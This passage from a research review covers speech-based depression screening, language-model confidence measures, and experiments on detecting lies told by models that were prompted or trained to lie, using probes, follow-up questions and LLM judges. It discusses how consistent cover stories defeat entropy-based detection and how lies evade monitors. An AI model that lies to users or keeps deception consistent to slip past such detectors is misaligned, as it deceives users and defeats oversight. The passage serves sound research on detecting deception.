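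One exception was particles (small words such as "not"), which were more common in psychosis than in healthy speech and slightly less common in depression. This could be a useful lead, but with 51 measures and only 18 people with mood disorders, we would expect a few exceptions by chance.

### Changing the topic within one interview

All the tests so far compare different people, who can differ in many ways. Ishikawa and Duke avoided this by comparing passages from the same person's interview in E-DAIC. They had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 3 for how much it dealt with symptoms of depression. They then ran separate text and audio classifiers on the passages with a lot of symptom talk and on those with little or none.

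The text classifier's estimated probability of depression was 0.422 higher, on average, for the passages about symptoms than for the other passages. The audio classifier's estimate hardly changed (−0.004). Both sets of passages came from the same people, with the same diagnoses and microphones, so the text classifier was responding mainly to what people were talking about.

This must have affected people without depression too. The average covers 275 people, of whom 86 were depressed by Ishikawa and Duke's labels. Even if the probability had risen from 0 to 1 for every depressed person, it would have had to rise by about 0.16 on average for the other 189 to bring the overall figure to 0.422. The classifier may therefore give a healthy person a higher probability of depression after they mention sleeping badly than it did a few minutes earlier.

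The result for audio is harder to interpret. The similar scores for both sets of passages could mean that the classifier detects something stable in the voice regardless of topic, but a classifier that detects nothing would also give similar scores. For text, the effect might be larger or smaller if the language model rated the passages using a different method.

### Disclosure and involuntary traces

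Ishikawa and Duke themselves give a good reply to the topic test, which is that talking about symptoms is valid clinical evidence. Psychiatrists ask about mood, sleep and suicidal thoughts because the answers help them make a diagnosis. A classifier that ignored those answers would lose the most useful part of the interview.

The best ranking of patients in their study, by the general language model gpt-oss-120b, supports this reply. Without any training on the dataset, the model had an AUROC of 0.825 after reading both sides of each conversation. A smaller classifier trained on the participants' words had an AUROC of 0.647.

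Ishikawa and Duke argue that the language model could not have used the shortcut that Burdisso and colleagues found, because it never saw the labels and so could not learn which questions went with them. But the model could infer from a question like "do you still go to therapy now" that the person has been in therapy, without ever seeing a label. Ishikawa and Duke did not test the model on the participants' words alone, so we don't know how much the questions helped.

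The labels also favour a reader who pays attention to symptoms, because they come from the PHQ-8, a form on which participants report their own symptoms. Since gpt-oss-120b was prompted to estimate the answer to each of the form's eight items, its task was largely to predict participants' answers on the form from what they said aloud.

The AUROC of 0.825 is therefore mostly evidence about disclosure, which is information that people choose to give, such as "I was diagnosed two years ago". Many researchers had hoped instead to find involuntary traces, which are features of speech that reveal a person's state whether or not the person wants to reveal it. Coherence, pauses and pronouns all seemed to be candidates, but the involuntary traces described so far have been weak or have depended on the language, task or group.

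If a patient wants help, a screening program may need only what the patient discloses, although a short questionnaire could collect much of the same information. Disclosure is far less useful when someone hides suicidal thoughts from their doctor, or when nobody asks about them. A language model that was trying to deceive its user would have a similar reason not to disclose the deception.

Some researchers have tried to control for disclosure by deleting the most obvious examples. *DepressionAgent* (2026) describes a system that detects depression in video blogs using text, sound and images. Removing explicit words about depression from the text lowered the system's accuracy only from 92.43% to 90.17%. But the remaining text could still disclose symptoms, such as crying every night, and the system also had the sound and images.

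*MATCHA* (2026) removed either the names of the disorders alone or the names and other clinical terms from Chinese social media posts about seven disorders. Removing the names caused most of the loss in the classifiers' performance, and removing the other terms made little further difference. The loss was about twice as large for posts in online communities, where people discuss their disorders openly, as for posts on users' public timelines. The classifiers clearly used more than the names, but they were predicting which community a user belonged to, not a clinical diagnosis.

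Deleting words can't settle the question, because people can describe their symptoms in so many ways. A more direct test, which none of the studies described here ran, would be to record depressed and healthy people while all of them were trying to seem well. If a classifier could still tell the two groups apart, and also passed the tests for confounds, that would be good evidence of an involuntary trace.

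## Experiments comparing a model's stated confidence with other measures of its uncertainty

When researchers ask a language model how sure it is, they rely on its self-report, just as clinicians do when they ask a patient about sleep. Researchers can also ask the model the same question ten times, without mentioning confidence, and check how much the answers disagree. This disagreement is closer to an involuntary sign of uncertainty, because it appears whether or not the model expresses any doubt. Several research teams have compared the two measures with each other and with measurements from inside the model.

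### Three measures that need only text

The cheapest measure is a stated number, because the model can give it in the same reply as its answer.

Language models often use hedging words such as "probably" and "I think" without being asked to, but researchers need a way to interpret them. In a method from *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), a second language model reads each sentence and estimates the probability that it is true. This judge, a version of Llama 4, gave higher numbers to "almost certain" than to "probably not". This suggests that it can interpret English hedges, but the model that wrote them may have used them differently.

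Measuring agreement among repeated answers takes more work. The best-known version is semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. The software samples several answers to one question, groups the answers that mean the same thing and calculates

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c and the sum covers all the groups. Suppose a model names a city ten times, giving Lyon six times, Nice three times and Lille once. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23, or about 0.90 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Ten matching answers would give 0, and ten different ones would give 2.30.

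Farquhar and colleagues put two answers in the same group if each implied the other in the context of the question, so "Lyon" and "It's Lyon" count as one. A separate language model made these judgements, sometimes wrongly. In one case, a model was asked when a British broadcaster's digital service was launched, and it gave only the year in one answer and the exact date in two others. The software treated the year and the date as different meanings and flagged the answer as unreliable.

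The main version of semantic entropy weights each answer by its token probabilities. A simpler version, used in the example, counts the answers and performed about as well. An observer can therefore calculate the simpler version from text alone, using roughly ten times the computation needed for a single answer.

### Comparison with token probabilities and probes

Farquhar and colleagues tested how well each measure identified wrong answers, using 30 combinations of models and question sets. Semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, had an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy from token probabilities without this grouping scored 0.691, partly because it treats "Lyon" and "It's Lyon" as different answers. P(True), the probability a model gives to "True" when asked about its own answer, scored 0.698. A probe trained to predict whether the answer was right scored 0.687, and did worse when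 its training questions came from other datasets.

A method that can work from text alone therefore beat an internal readout. But the probe was simple and used only the final layer, and most of the models (Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral) are now very old. An AUROC of 0.79 is also modest. Under the bell-curve assumption, it corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 0.72, close to the pooled figure for detecting depression from language.

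Token probabilities and repeated answers can appear to give conflicting measures of a model's uncertainty. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes one case in which a very small model answered "D" to a multiple-choice question with a token entropy of 0.000 bits, meaning almost no uncertainty. Five sampled answers were D, A, B, D and C, which gives a semantic entropy of 1.922 bits. The paper concludes that the model was confident about each token but not about the answer.

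That explanation can't be right if both numbers describe the same probabilities. A model that gives "D" a probability above 0.999 would produce five Ds in a row more than 99% of the time. The repeated answers must have come from different settings or a different prompt, or the entropy calculation was wrong. Comparisons between text and internal measures therefore need the same conditions for both.

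### The October 2026 audit of five Qwen models

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of the three kinds of signal. The researchers pre-registered their hypotheses and pass marks, fixing them before seeing the results. They tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Four were instruction-tuned (trained further to follow instructions) and one was a base model, trained only to continue text.

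The models answered six sets of 500 questions, three on factual recall and three on mathematics. With five models, this made 30 combinations. For each question, the researchers sampled ten answers to measure agreement, and they asked about confidence in three ways:

- a number from 0 to 100;
- one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea";
- a choice between answering and passing, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass.

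If the number, the label and the choice all measure the same underlying confidence, they should rank the questions similarly. Ghosh and colleagues required a correlation of at least 0.60 between each pair. The number and the label correlated at 0.126, the number and the choice at −0.069, and the label and the choice at 0.247.

One reason is that the numbers hardly varied, which left little variation to correlate with other measures. Of 15,000 numerical replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher. The replies were also inconsistent. Someone with probability *p* of being right can expect *p* − 2(1 − *p*) points from answering, which is positive whenever *p* is above two-thirds. A model that is 90% confident should therefore always answer, yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated at least 90% confidence. In questionnaire terminology, stated confidence lacked measurement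 invariance across three versions of the same question.

### Why good calibration can be uninformative

The audit also shows how stated confidence can score well on the most common measure of calibration while revealing little. A model that always states its average accuracy is perfectly calibrated, as described earlier, but it has no resolution. To calculate resolution, researchers group the answers by confidence and average the squared difference between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy.

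Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 30 right. The first states 30% confidence every time. The second states 70% confidence on 40 questions and gets 24 of them right (60%). On the other 60, it states 20% confidence and gets 6 right (10%).

| | Always states 30% | States 70% or 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Average calibration error | 0 | 0.10 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.06 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.16 |

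The resolution of the second model is 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.3)² + 0.6 × (0.1 − 0.3)² = 0.06. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It improves with both calibration and resolution. The second model is worse calibrated but far more useful, because a user can check the 60 doubtful answers and keep most of the correct ones.

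Ghosh and colleagues found the same pattern in 842 questions for which they had all three signals. The models got about 28% of them right.

| Signal | Average calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence (labels) | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Agreement had the worst calibration but twice the resolution of stated confidence. Because 28% of answers were right, the maximum possible resolution was about 0.20. Agreement reached roughly a third of that, and stated confidence about a sixth.

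Stated confidence was well calibrated partly because the researchers had rescaled the scores to match the models' actual accuracy within each combination of model and question set. In nine of the ten combinations that contributed questions, the rescaled confidence never exceeded 50%. The models' original replies expressed far more certainty than the rescaled scores.

Rescaling within each combination also creates a problem like the dataset-identity problem in depression research. Even a model that gave the same reply to every question would get a high score on an easy set and a low score on a hard one, so some of the resolution in the table probably comes from differences between the sets. The correlation between stated confidence and the probe's score was 0.086 before rescaling and 0.83 afterwards. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the higher correlation mostly to differences in difficulty.

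### What the audit's probes detected

The probes in the audit had a different task from Farquhar's. They read the model's activations just before it began to answer and predicted whether its ten answers would disagree more than usual. A probe could succeed at this without detecting whether the answers were right.

For factual recall, probes became informative on average about 7% of the way through the network's layers, compared with 28% for mathematics. Ghosh and colleagues also trained a classifier on the frequencies of words in the question, with no access to the model. In 9 of the 11 recall combinations with usable probes, this classifier did at least as well as the probe at the first informative layer. The early signal may therefore reflect the wording of the question rather than whether the model can recall the fact. Questions about obscure people, for example, may contain different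 words from questions about famous ones.

Later layers seem to contain information beyond word frequency. At its best layer, the probe beat the word-frequency classifier in all 11 combinations, with an average AUROC of 0.88 compared with 0.81. Picking the best of 21 layers inflates the probe's average somewhat, so its real advantage is probably smaller.

The evidence for a difference in depth between recall and mathematics is also weaker than it appears from the averages. The difference passed the pre-registered test, which used five layers, but a stricter check gave *p* = 0.052. A follow-up with 21 layers gave *p* = 0.004, but the team designed it after seeing the first results. The gap shrinks from 21 to 13 percentage points when the primary-school arithmetic questions are excluded.

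The results contradicted two of the five hypotheses, did not support a third, and partly supported the one about depth. The researchers could not test the last, which compared base and instruction-tuned models, because the base model used almost exclusively two of the five confidence labels. All the models come from one family and are small by current standards, so the exact figures may not hold for other models.

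### Stated confidence and token probabilities in 30 models

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about stated confidence in a broader study, *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*. They tested 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on eight multiple-choice or yes/no tasks, and compared the confidence each model stated on a scale from 0 to 10 with the probability it gave to its chosen answer.

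For individual questions, the average correlation between the two measures was 0.135, so they shared about 2% of their variation. When the researchers averaged both measures for each combination of task, model and prompt, the correlation was 0.483. This was largely because instruction-tuned models had higher values on both measures than base models, which creates a correlation when the two kinds of model are pooled. Among the instruction-tuned models alone, the correlation was −0.005. Comparing averages can therefore make stated confidence look far more informative than it is for any one answer.

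Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a "lossy channel". If a model writes 9 whenever its internal probability is between 0.5 and 1, a reader can't tell those probabilities apart. The internal probabilities were often compressed too, because many instruction-tuned models gave nearly every answer they chose a probability close to 1. The low correlation therefore doesn't show that stated confidence is the faulty measure, and the researchers don't treat token probabilities as the truth.

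Adding criticism, praise or irrelevant text before the question raised stated confidence and weakened its link with token probabilities. Telling the model to reflect its internal probabilities made no significant difference. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that, in longer conversations, a small Qwen model's stated confidence changed mainly with the number of turns rather than in response to evidence.

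A model's stated confidence can be useful when combined with repeated sampling, even if it is a weak signal alone. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, each question 16 times and chose the most common answer, which was right 73.1% of the time. Weighting each answer by the model's stated confidence raised this to 78.3%.

Token probabilities can fail too. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) reports a test of two small models that read images. On clear photographs of food, one model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.49 and its token probabilities 0.92, but the model got 99 of 100 photographs right, so both figures depend on a single mistake. With severe glare, which caused about 13 mistakes, the AUROCs were 0.69 and 0.91. When Ferdous made the photographs very dark, accuracy fell to 22%, but average stated confidence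 fell by only 0.03 and average token probability by 0.06, too little for either to be a useful warning.

### Whether confidence affects what a model does

A signal that predicts correctness poorly might still reflect something that influences the model's behaviour. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions and recorded the models' token probabilities and stated confidence. They then repeated the questions with an option not to answer.

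GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. Its earlier token probabilities were a much better predictor of which questions it would decline than the questions' difficulty or subject matter. Adding stated confidence improved the prediction in all four models, even though it was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. This is good evidence that stated confidence isn't just noise or a stock phrase.

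To test for a causal effect, the researchers altered the activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They calculated the average difference between its activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted that difference while it answered new questions. The model declined 28.2% of questions when its activations were unaltered, 66.5% when they were pushed towards low confidence, and 7.0% when they were pushed towards high confidence.

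The intervention clearly changed behaviour, but it may have changed more than confidence. Kumaran and colleagues defined high confidence as a large gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for declining, so the direction they added could encode a tendency to answer as well as confidence in the answer. The same problem affects their estimate that 67% of the effect passed through confidence, because their measure of confidence included the probability of declining, which is almost the same as the outcome.

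Probes gave further evidence that stated confidence and token probabilities reflect partly different things. Gemma's activations just before it answered explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in token-based confidence, and most of what they explained in each measure was independent of the other. The same activations predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of only 0.59, so a signal can track a model's internal confidence fairly well but still be a poor guide to whether its answers are right.

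### Hedging words from one task to another

A reader could learn what "probably" means in a model's answers, even if people use the word differently, as long as the model uses it consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested for this consistency in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, using 13 models and 11 sets of questions. For each hedge, they calculated the average share of a model's other sampled answers that were consistent with the sentence containing it. If an average of 70% of the other answers were consistent with sentences containing "I think", its value was 0.70.

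These values were fairly stable within a task but less so between tasks. For GPT-5, predicting a sentence's consistency from its hedge gave an average error of 0.11 on new questions from the same task and 0.26 on other tasks. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the errors were 0.08 and 0.12. Gemini's smaller errors don't necessarily mean it hedges more reliably, since the values of its hedges were all close together.

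Hedges ranked in a similar order across tasks for most models, but much of this consistency came from Liu and Cohan counting the absence of a hedge as a category. When they removed that category, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although it hardly changed for one small Qwen model. For many models, whether the model hedges may be more informative than which hedge it uses.

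A model can express uncertainty better in words than in numbers. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi gave Qwen3-4B short puzzles about which box held a pencil. The clues left only one possible box in some puzzles and at least two in 300 others, where certainty was unjustified. The model expressed certainty on 14% of these 300 when it could use words such as "might", 27% when it could say "I don't know" and 80% when it had to give a score from 1 to 5.

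The 80% figure may overstate the problem, because the prompt asked for a score without first asking for an answer, and the model might have been certain that the clues were insufficient. But a further experiment suggests that the version with scores works differently from the other two versions. Strengthening 20 internal features linked to uncertainty corrected 32 of 34 errors in the version with words, 30 of 82 in the version with "I don't know" and 1 of 241 in the version with scores.

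### Answer length as a confound

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) explain in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* how answer length can make a measure of uncertainty look accurate. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it falls as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a one-token answer has a probability of 0.90 and a six-token answer has a probability of 0.53.

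Many benchmarks also penalise length when judging whether an answer is right. They measure its word overlap with a reference answer and mark it wrong if the F1 score is below a cut-off, often 0.5. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1, but "The capital of France is Paris" scores only 0.29 because five of its six words don't match. The longer answer therefore appears both uncertain and wrong, which counts as a success for the uncertainty measure even though the answer is correct.

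Santilli and colleagues compared eight uncertainty measures on four models and four question sets, varying only how they marked the answers. When they used word overlap or similar methods, counting the words or characters in an answer was competitive with the other measures. When a language model marked the answers, this count performed worst. Language-model judges agreed with human marking of 450 answers better than the other marking methods did.

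Random marking errors would pull every measure's AUROC towards 0.5 without favouring any of them. Errors that depend on length are worse, because they raise the scores of measures that also depend on length. Psychiatric studies have a similar problem with word count. A language-model judge can also share a bias, such as a preference for a certain writing style, with the measure it is used to test. Santilli and colleagues recommend checking any judge against people first.

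### Frontier models

The most capable models state their confidence more accurately than the small open ones, but they vary a lot. In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered 200 private multiple-choice questions and gave the probability that each answer was right. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access scored 0.105. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25%.

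Brier scores also reward accuracy, so these results don't show that the best models matched the volunteer at judging their own answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time and the volunteer 70.5%. If each had stated that percentage as their confidence in every answer, Gemini would have scored 0.143 and the volunteer 0.208. Judging each answer separately brought Gemini's score 28% below these baselines and the volunteer's about half below.

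Some of the models' success may also come from recognising the type of question. A quarter of the questions were supposedly unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The models tended to state 25% confidence in their answers to these, but the stronger models got far more than 25% right. They may have learned to express doubt about such questions regardless of how strongly they favoured one answer.

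More recent models differ just as much. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had six of them answer 41 questions about financial documents three times each. With only the relevant documents available, GPT-5.6-sol stated at least 90% confidence for all 123 answers, averaging 98.5%, but got 82.9% right. The confidence stated by Anthropic's Fable 5 better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. It was right on 94.8% of the 97 answers it gave with at least 90% confidence, and on 65% of the 20 it gave with 80% to 89%.

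Sánchez then mixed the relevant documents in with others and found that the six models stated at least 80% confidence for 72% of their wrong answers. But the automatic marking sometimes rejected correct answers because of the format of a date or an amount. After a provisional correction, the figure fell to about 50%, so many of the apparent cases of overconfidence were marking errors, but many others were real.

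*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that when newer models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judge whether a text is faithful to its source, their verdicts fit their stated confidence better than those of earlier models. However, the verdict and the stated confidence are both outputs, and they could be consistent with each other but wrong. Stated confidence also doesn't show how firmly a model will hold to an answer. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 stated higher confidence for right answers than for wrong ones, but was extremely prone to changing its answer when told it was wrong.

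### Training models to state their confidence

If repeated answers contain information that a model's stated confidence leaves out, training might teach the model to include it. Cacioli (2026) tried this with Gemma 3 4B, a small model, in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*. Before training, the model gave nearly every answer the highest confidence, and these ratings had an AUROC of 0.554. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions, counted how many of the ten were right, and trained the model to state a matching confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.

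The pre-registered version failed, with an AUROC of 0.509. Cacioli had kept only questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model false answers. Almost all the remaining examples had high confidence targets, so the model had few examples of when to state low confidence. When Cacioli put the other questions back, the AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained with the same confidence values shuffled among the questions stayed at 0.501, so learning the format alone did not produce the improvement.

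The second result is promising but exploratory, and it had drawbacks. The model stated a confidence of either 5% or 95% for nearly every question. It was right on 22.3% of the questions where it stated 5% and 77.1% of those where it stated 95%. Its accuracy on trivia fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test that was not part of its training, its stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.616, compared with 0.837 for the best probe of the original model on the trivia questions.

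Cacioli describes the training as compressing the agreement among ten answers, which had an AUROC of 0.999, into one statement. But the 0.999 comes from counting correct answers, which requires an answer key, so an observer could not achieve it from the text alone. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its answers agree perfectly but the count is zero. The training therefore taught the model to predict its success rate rather than to report how much its answers agree.

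*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) trains a model to choose hedges that match how much its sampled answers vary, while trying to leave the answers unchanged. If this works, the hedges would better indicate how much the sampled answers agree, but the model would still sound confident when it gives the same wrong answer each time.

Training can also change what token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers indicate. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model trained to decline unanswerable questions gives "I don't know" with high token probabilities, so its refusals look the same as confident facts. Ten such refusals to the same question would also agree perfectly. Anyone who set a cut-off for either measure before the training would need to reset it afterwards.

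### Consistently wrong answers

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change from one attempt to the next. They say it doesn't help when a model has learned a falsehood from its training data. If the model gives the same false answer ten times, the entropy is 0, as it would be for a well-known fact.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes. Wrong answers had slightly higher entropy on average (0.115, compared with 0.060 for correct ones), but the two groups overlapped too much for entropy to identify individual mistakes. With only five answers per question, the sample was small, though a larger one would not help detect a mistake that the model always repeats.

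Agreement also depends on the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks tokens. Suppose the three cities in the earlier example are single tokens with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.59, although nothing inside the model has changed. In line with this, *HACK* (2025) found more false answers with high apparent certainty at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1.

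Agreement therefore measures how consistently a model gives the same answer under particular conditions, and a model can repeat a deliberate falsehood as consistently as a true belief. A model that always gives the same cover story will have a semantic entropy of 0, and Farquhar and colleagues explicitly state that their method does not detect models that systematically mislead their users.

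## Experiments on detecting lies in models that were prompted or trained to lie

A model that tells the same cover story every time shows no sign of uncertainty, so researchers have also looked for signs of lying. Most define a lie as asserting something the speaker believes to be false. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) adds that the model must hold the contrary belief in the same conversation, because otherwise a detector has nothing to find. The definition does not require an intention to mislead, so it covers more than strategic deception.

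When a model writes that the Eiffel Tower is in London, it is lying only if it believes that the tower is in Paris and is asserting that it is in London. It may instead be mistaken, or be writing dialogue for a character in a story. Training may also have taught it to name the wrong city automatically whenever the user is called Alice.

A wrong answer can be a lie, an honest mistake, role-play or a trained reflex, and the text is the same in all four cases. To find out what a model believes, researchers usually ask it the same question under ordinary conditions. If it answers correctly then but incorrectly when instructed to lie, they label the incorrect answer a lie. This excludes most honest mistakes, but not role-play or trained reflexes.

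### Verbal cues to lying in people

People detect lies with an average accuracy of only about 54%, based on more than 24,000 judgements, but liars do choose slightly different words. Hauch (2015), in *Meta-analyses on the detection of deception with linguistic and verbal content cues*, pooled 44 studies in which software counted words in true and false accounts. Liars used fewer words overall and fewer terms such as "but" and "except" (a standardised difference of 0.24 for each), but more words expressing anger (0.27). A difference of 0.24 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.57, as weak as the link between pronouns and depression. Some cues reversed with context; for example, liars used "I" and "me" less than truth-tellers when describing negative events (0.27), but more when describing neutral ones (0.25). *Lessons From Pinocchio*, a later analysis based on simulations, argues that publication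 bias and small studies may have greatly inflated the published effects of many cues, so even these differences may be too large. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) used texts labelled by what the writer believed and found no significant correlation between the traditional cues and deception.

### Asking a suspected liar unrelated questions

A questioner can return a conversation with a language model to an earlier point and try again, which is impossible with a person. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, used this to build a lie detector. After the model makes a statement that may be a lie, they ask it an unrelated yes/no question, record the answer, and reset the conversation to the point just after the statement. They do this for each of 48 questions on a fixed list.

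A logistic regression then converts the answers into a probability:

P(lie) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₈x₄₈

Each *x* is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The training data determine the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The sum of the weighted answers and *b* is *z*. The probability of a lie is 0.5 when *z* is 0 and about 0.95 when *z* is 3.

Half the questions mention lying. Models that had just lied often answered yes to one of these, "Does it sometimes feel good to lie?" Ten are factual, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia. The other 14 have no right answer, including a question in an invented language and a request to pick randomly between yes and no. The obvious question, "Did you just lie?", was useless because GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model used for training, never admitted to lying.

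In early experiments, Pacchiardi and colleagues trained the detector on 1,792 answers from GPT-3.5, half of which were lies the model had been instructed to tell. On topics left out of training, the detector separated lies from truthful answers almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.99. Its AUROC was between 0.94 and 1.00 on four versions of the older GPT-3 that the researchers had trained to lie.

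The detector did worse when nobody had told the model to lie. In 52 role-play scenarios, the model had a reason to lie but no instruction, such as a pet-shop salesperson with a quota to meet and a dog breed prone to illness. The AUROC was 0.76. When a user suggested a wrong answer and the model agreed with it, the AUROC was 0.42, slightly worse than guessing. Results also varied between versions of the same model. Of five versions of LLaMA-7B trained to lie, four had AUROCs of 0.87 or more and the fifth had 0.46. (All these models are now very old.)

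Using log-probabilities instead of the yes/no answers helped most where the detector was weakest. The table shows the AUROCs of detectors that used only the questions about lying.

| Kind of lie | Yes/no answers | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed, on new question sets | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Instructed, about one topic only | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion | 0.46 | 0.73 |

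Someone who sees only the text would therefore get the lower scores on the more natural lies. They might be able to estimate the log-probabilities by asking each question many times, but Pacchiardi and colleagues did not test this.

It is also unclear whether the method detects a particular lie or a general tendency to lie. The detector's score correlated at 0.84 to 0.96 with how often the model would lie in its next answers. It raised false alarms when the prompt told the model to lie but the model had not yet lied, and it could miss a lie if the user then told the model to be truthful. However, it had an AUROC of 0.98 on models told to lie about only one topic, which should have had no reason to lie when answering unrelated questions.

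As printed, one example in the paper counts against the claim it is meant to support, that the detector predicts future lies well. After one prompt, the detector gave a 76% chance of further lying, and the model then lied 1% of the time. After another, the detector gave a 17% chance, and the model lied 28% of the time. The researchers may have swapped two of the numbers.

### Liars' Bench

By 2025, Kretschmar and colleagues had published Liars' Bench, a much broader collection of honest and dishonest replies for testing lie detectors. The replies came from several open models, some prompted to lie and others trained to. According to Cooney and colleagues, Kretschmar's team found that both the follow-up question method and probes had a balanced accuracy near chance in many settings.

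The settings differ in how they establish that a reply is a lie. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes three of them. In the simplest, the prompt tells the model to deceive, and a reply counts as a lie if the model gets wrong a statement that it otherwise gets right. In "harm-pressure choice", a reply counts as a lie if pressure makes the model switch from its usual answer. In the "convincing game", the model lies by contradicting its established description of itself.

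Some of these labels are doubtful, which may partly explain why a detector performs near chance. In the convincing game, for instance, the prompt may change what the model believes about itself, as in the earlier example of Gemini and Qwen.

In an early version of the harm-pressure questions, which Kretschmar and colleagues later revised, a user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that the correct answer would help them make a bioweapon, and demanded a single letter in reply. When Smith and colleagues tried this on Google's Gemma 3 27B, it often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. Such an explanation would undermine an attempt to deceive the user, so the model may have been trying to refuse while following the instruction to reply with a letter.

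Cooney and colleagues also checked the answer key for the later version, using a model without the usual safety refusals. For replies from Llama 3.3 70B, the checking model's answers differed from the key in 34% of the cases labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. An error in the key does not always make the label wrong, because a model can believe a wrong answer and lie by giving another. But if a model switches from a wrong answer to the right one under pressure, it is hard to argue that it was trying to withhold dangerous information. The researchers don't know how much these errors affected the published results.

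### The UK AI Security Institute's tests on 31 models

In June 2026, Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published the most thorough test of lie detectors so far. They tested the detectors first on models they had prompted to lie, then on models they had trained to lie.

For the first test, they took trivia questions with checked answers and kept those that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. The model then answered each question twice, once after being told to be honest and once after a prompt that led it to lie. They used 64 prompts of each kind and collected about 5,000 replies per model. The lying prompts gave various motives, such as pressure and role-play, and half also told the model to stick to its lie if challenged.

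They compared four detectors:

- The follow-up question method, using log-probabilities for 50 unrelated questions.
- The "Apollo" probe, based on earlier work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which reads the model's activations while it writes its reply.
- A new "Did-You-Lie" probe, which reads the activations at the point where the model answers yes or no to the question of whether it lied.
- A judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the model's written reasoning and its reply, but not the prompt that told it to lie.

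The judge rated from 0 to 10 how confident it was that the model was lying, and the researchers counted 8 or more as a detection. They set the cut-offs for the other three detectors so that each flagged 1% of replies to ordinary requests. This procedure is realistic because it doesn't require examples of a model's lies.

The detectors did fairly well on prompted lies. Median balanced accuracy across the models was 0.84 for the Apollo probe, 0.82 for the Did-You-Lie probe and 0.81 for the follow-up questions. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 between a detector's accuracy and a model's score on a general capability index. These results are encouraging, but the researchers did not tell the models to keep their lies out of their written reasoning. That instruction might have made the judge's task harder.

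The judge depended heavily on the written reasoning. It had a balanced accuracy of 0.95 or more on many recent models that reason before they answer, but only 0.52 to 0.60 on Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models, which do not. These four were also among the least capable models, which may explain part of the difference. But Apollo scored 0.74 to 0.84 on them, so their lies could be detected. The judge apparently could not tell from the answers alone whether the models were lying or mistaken.

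### Thirteen models trained to lie

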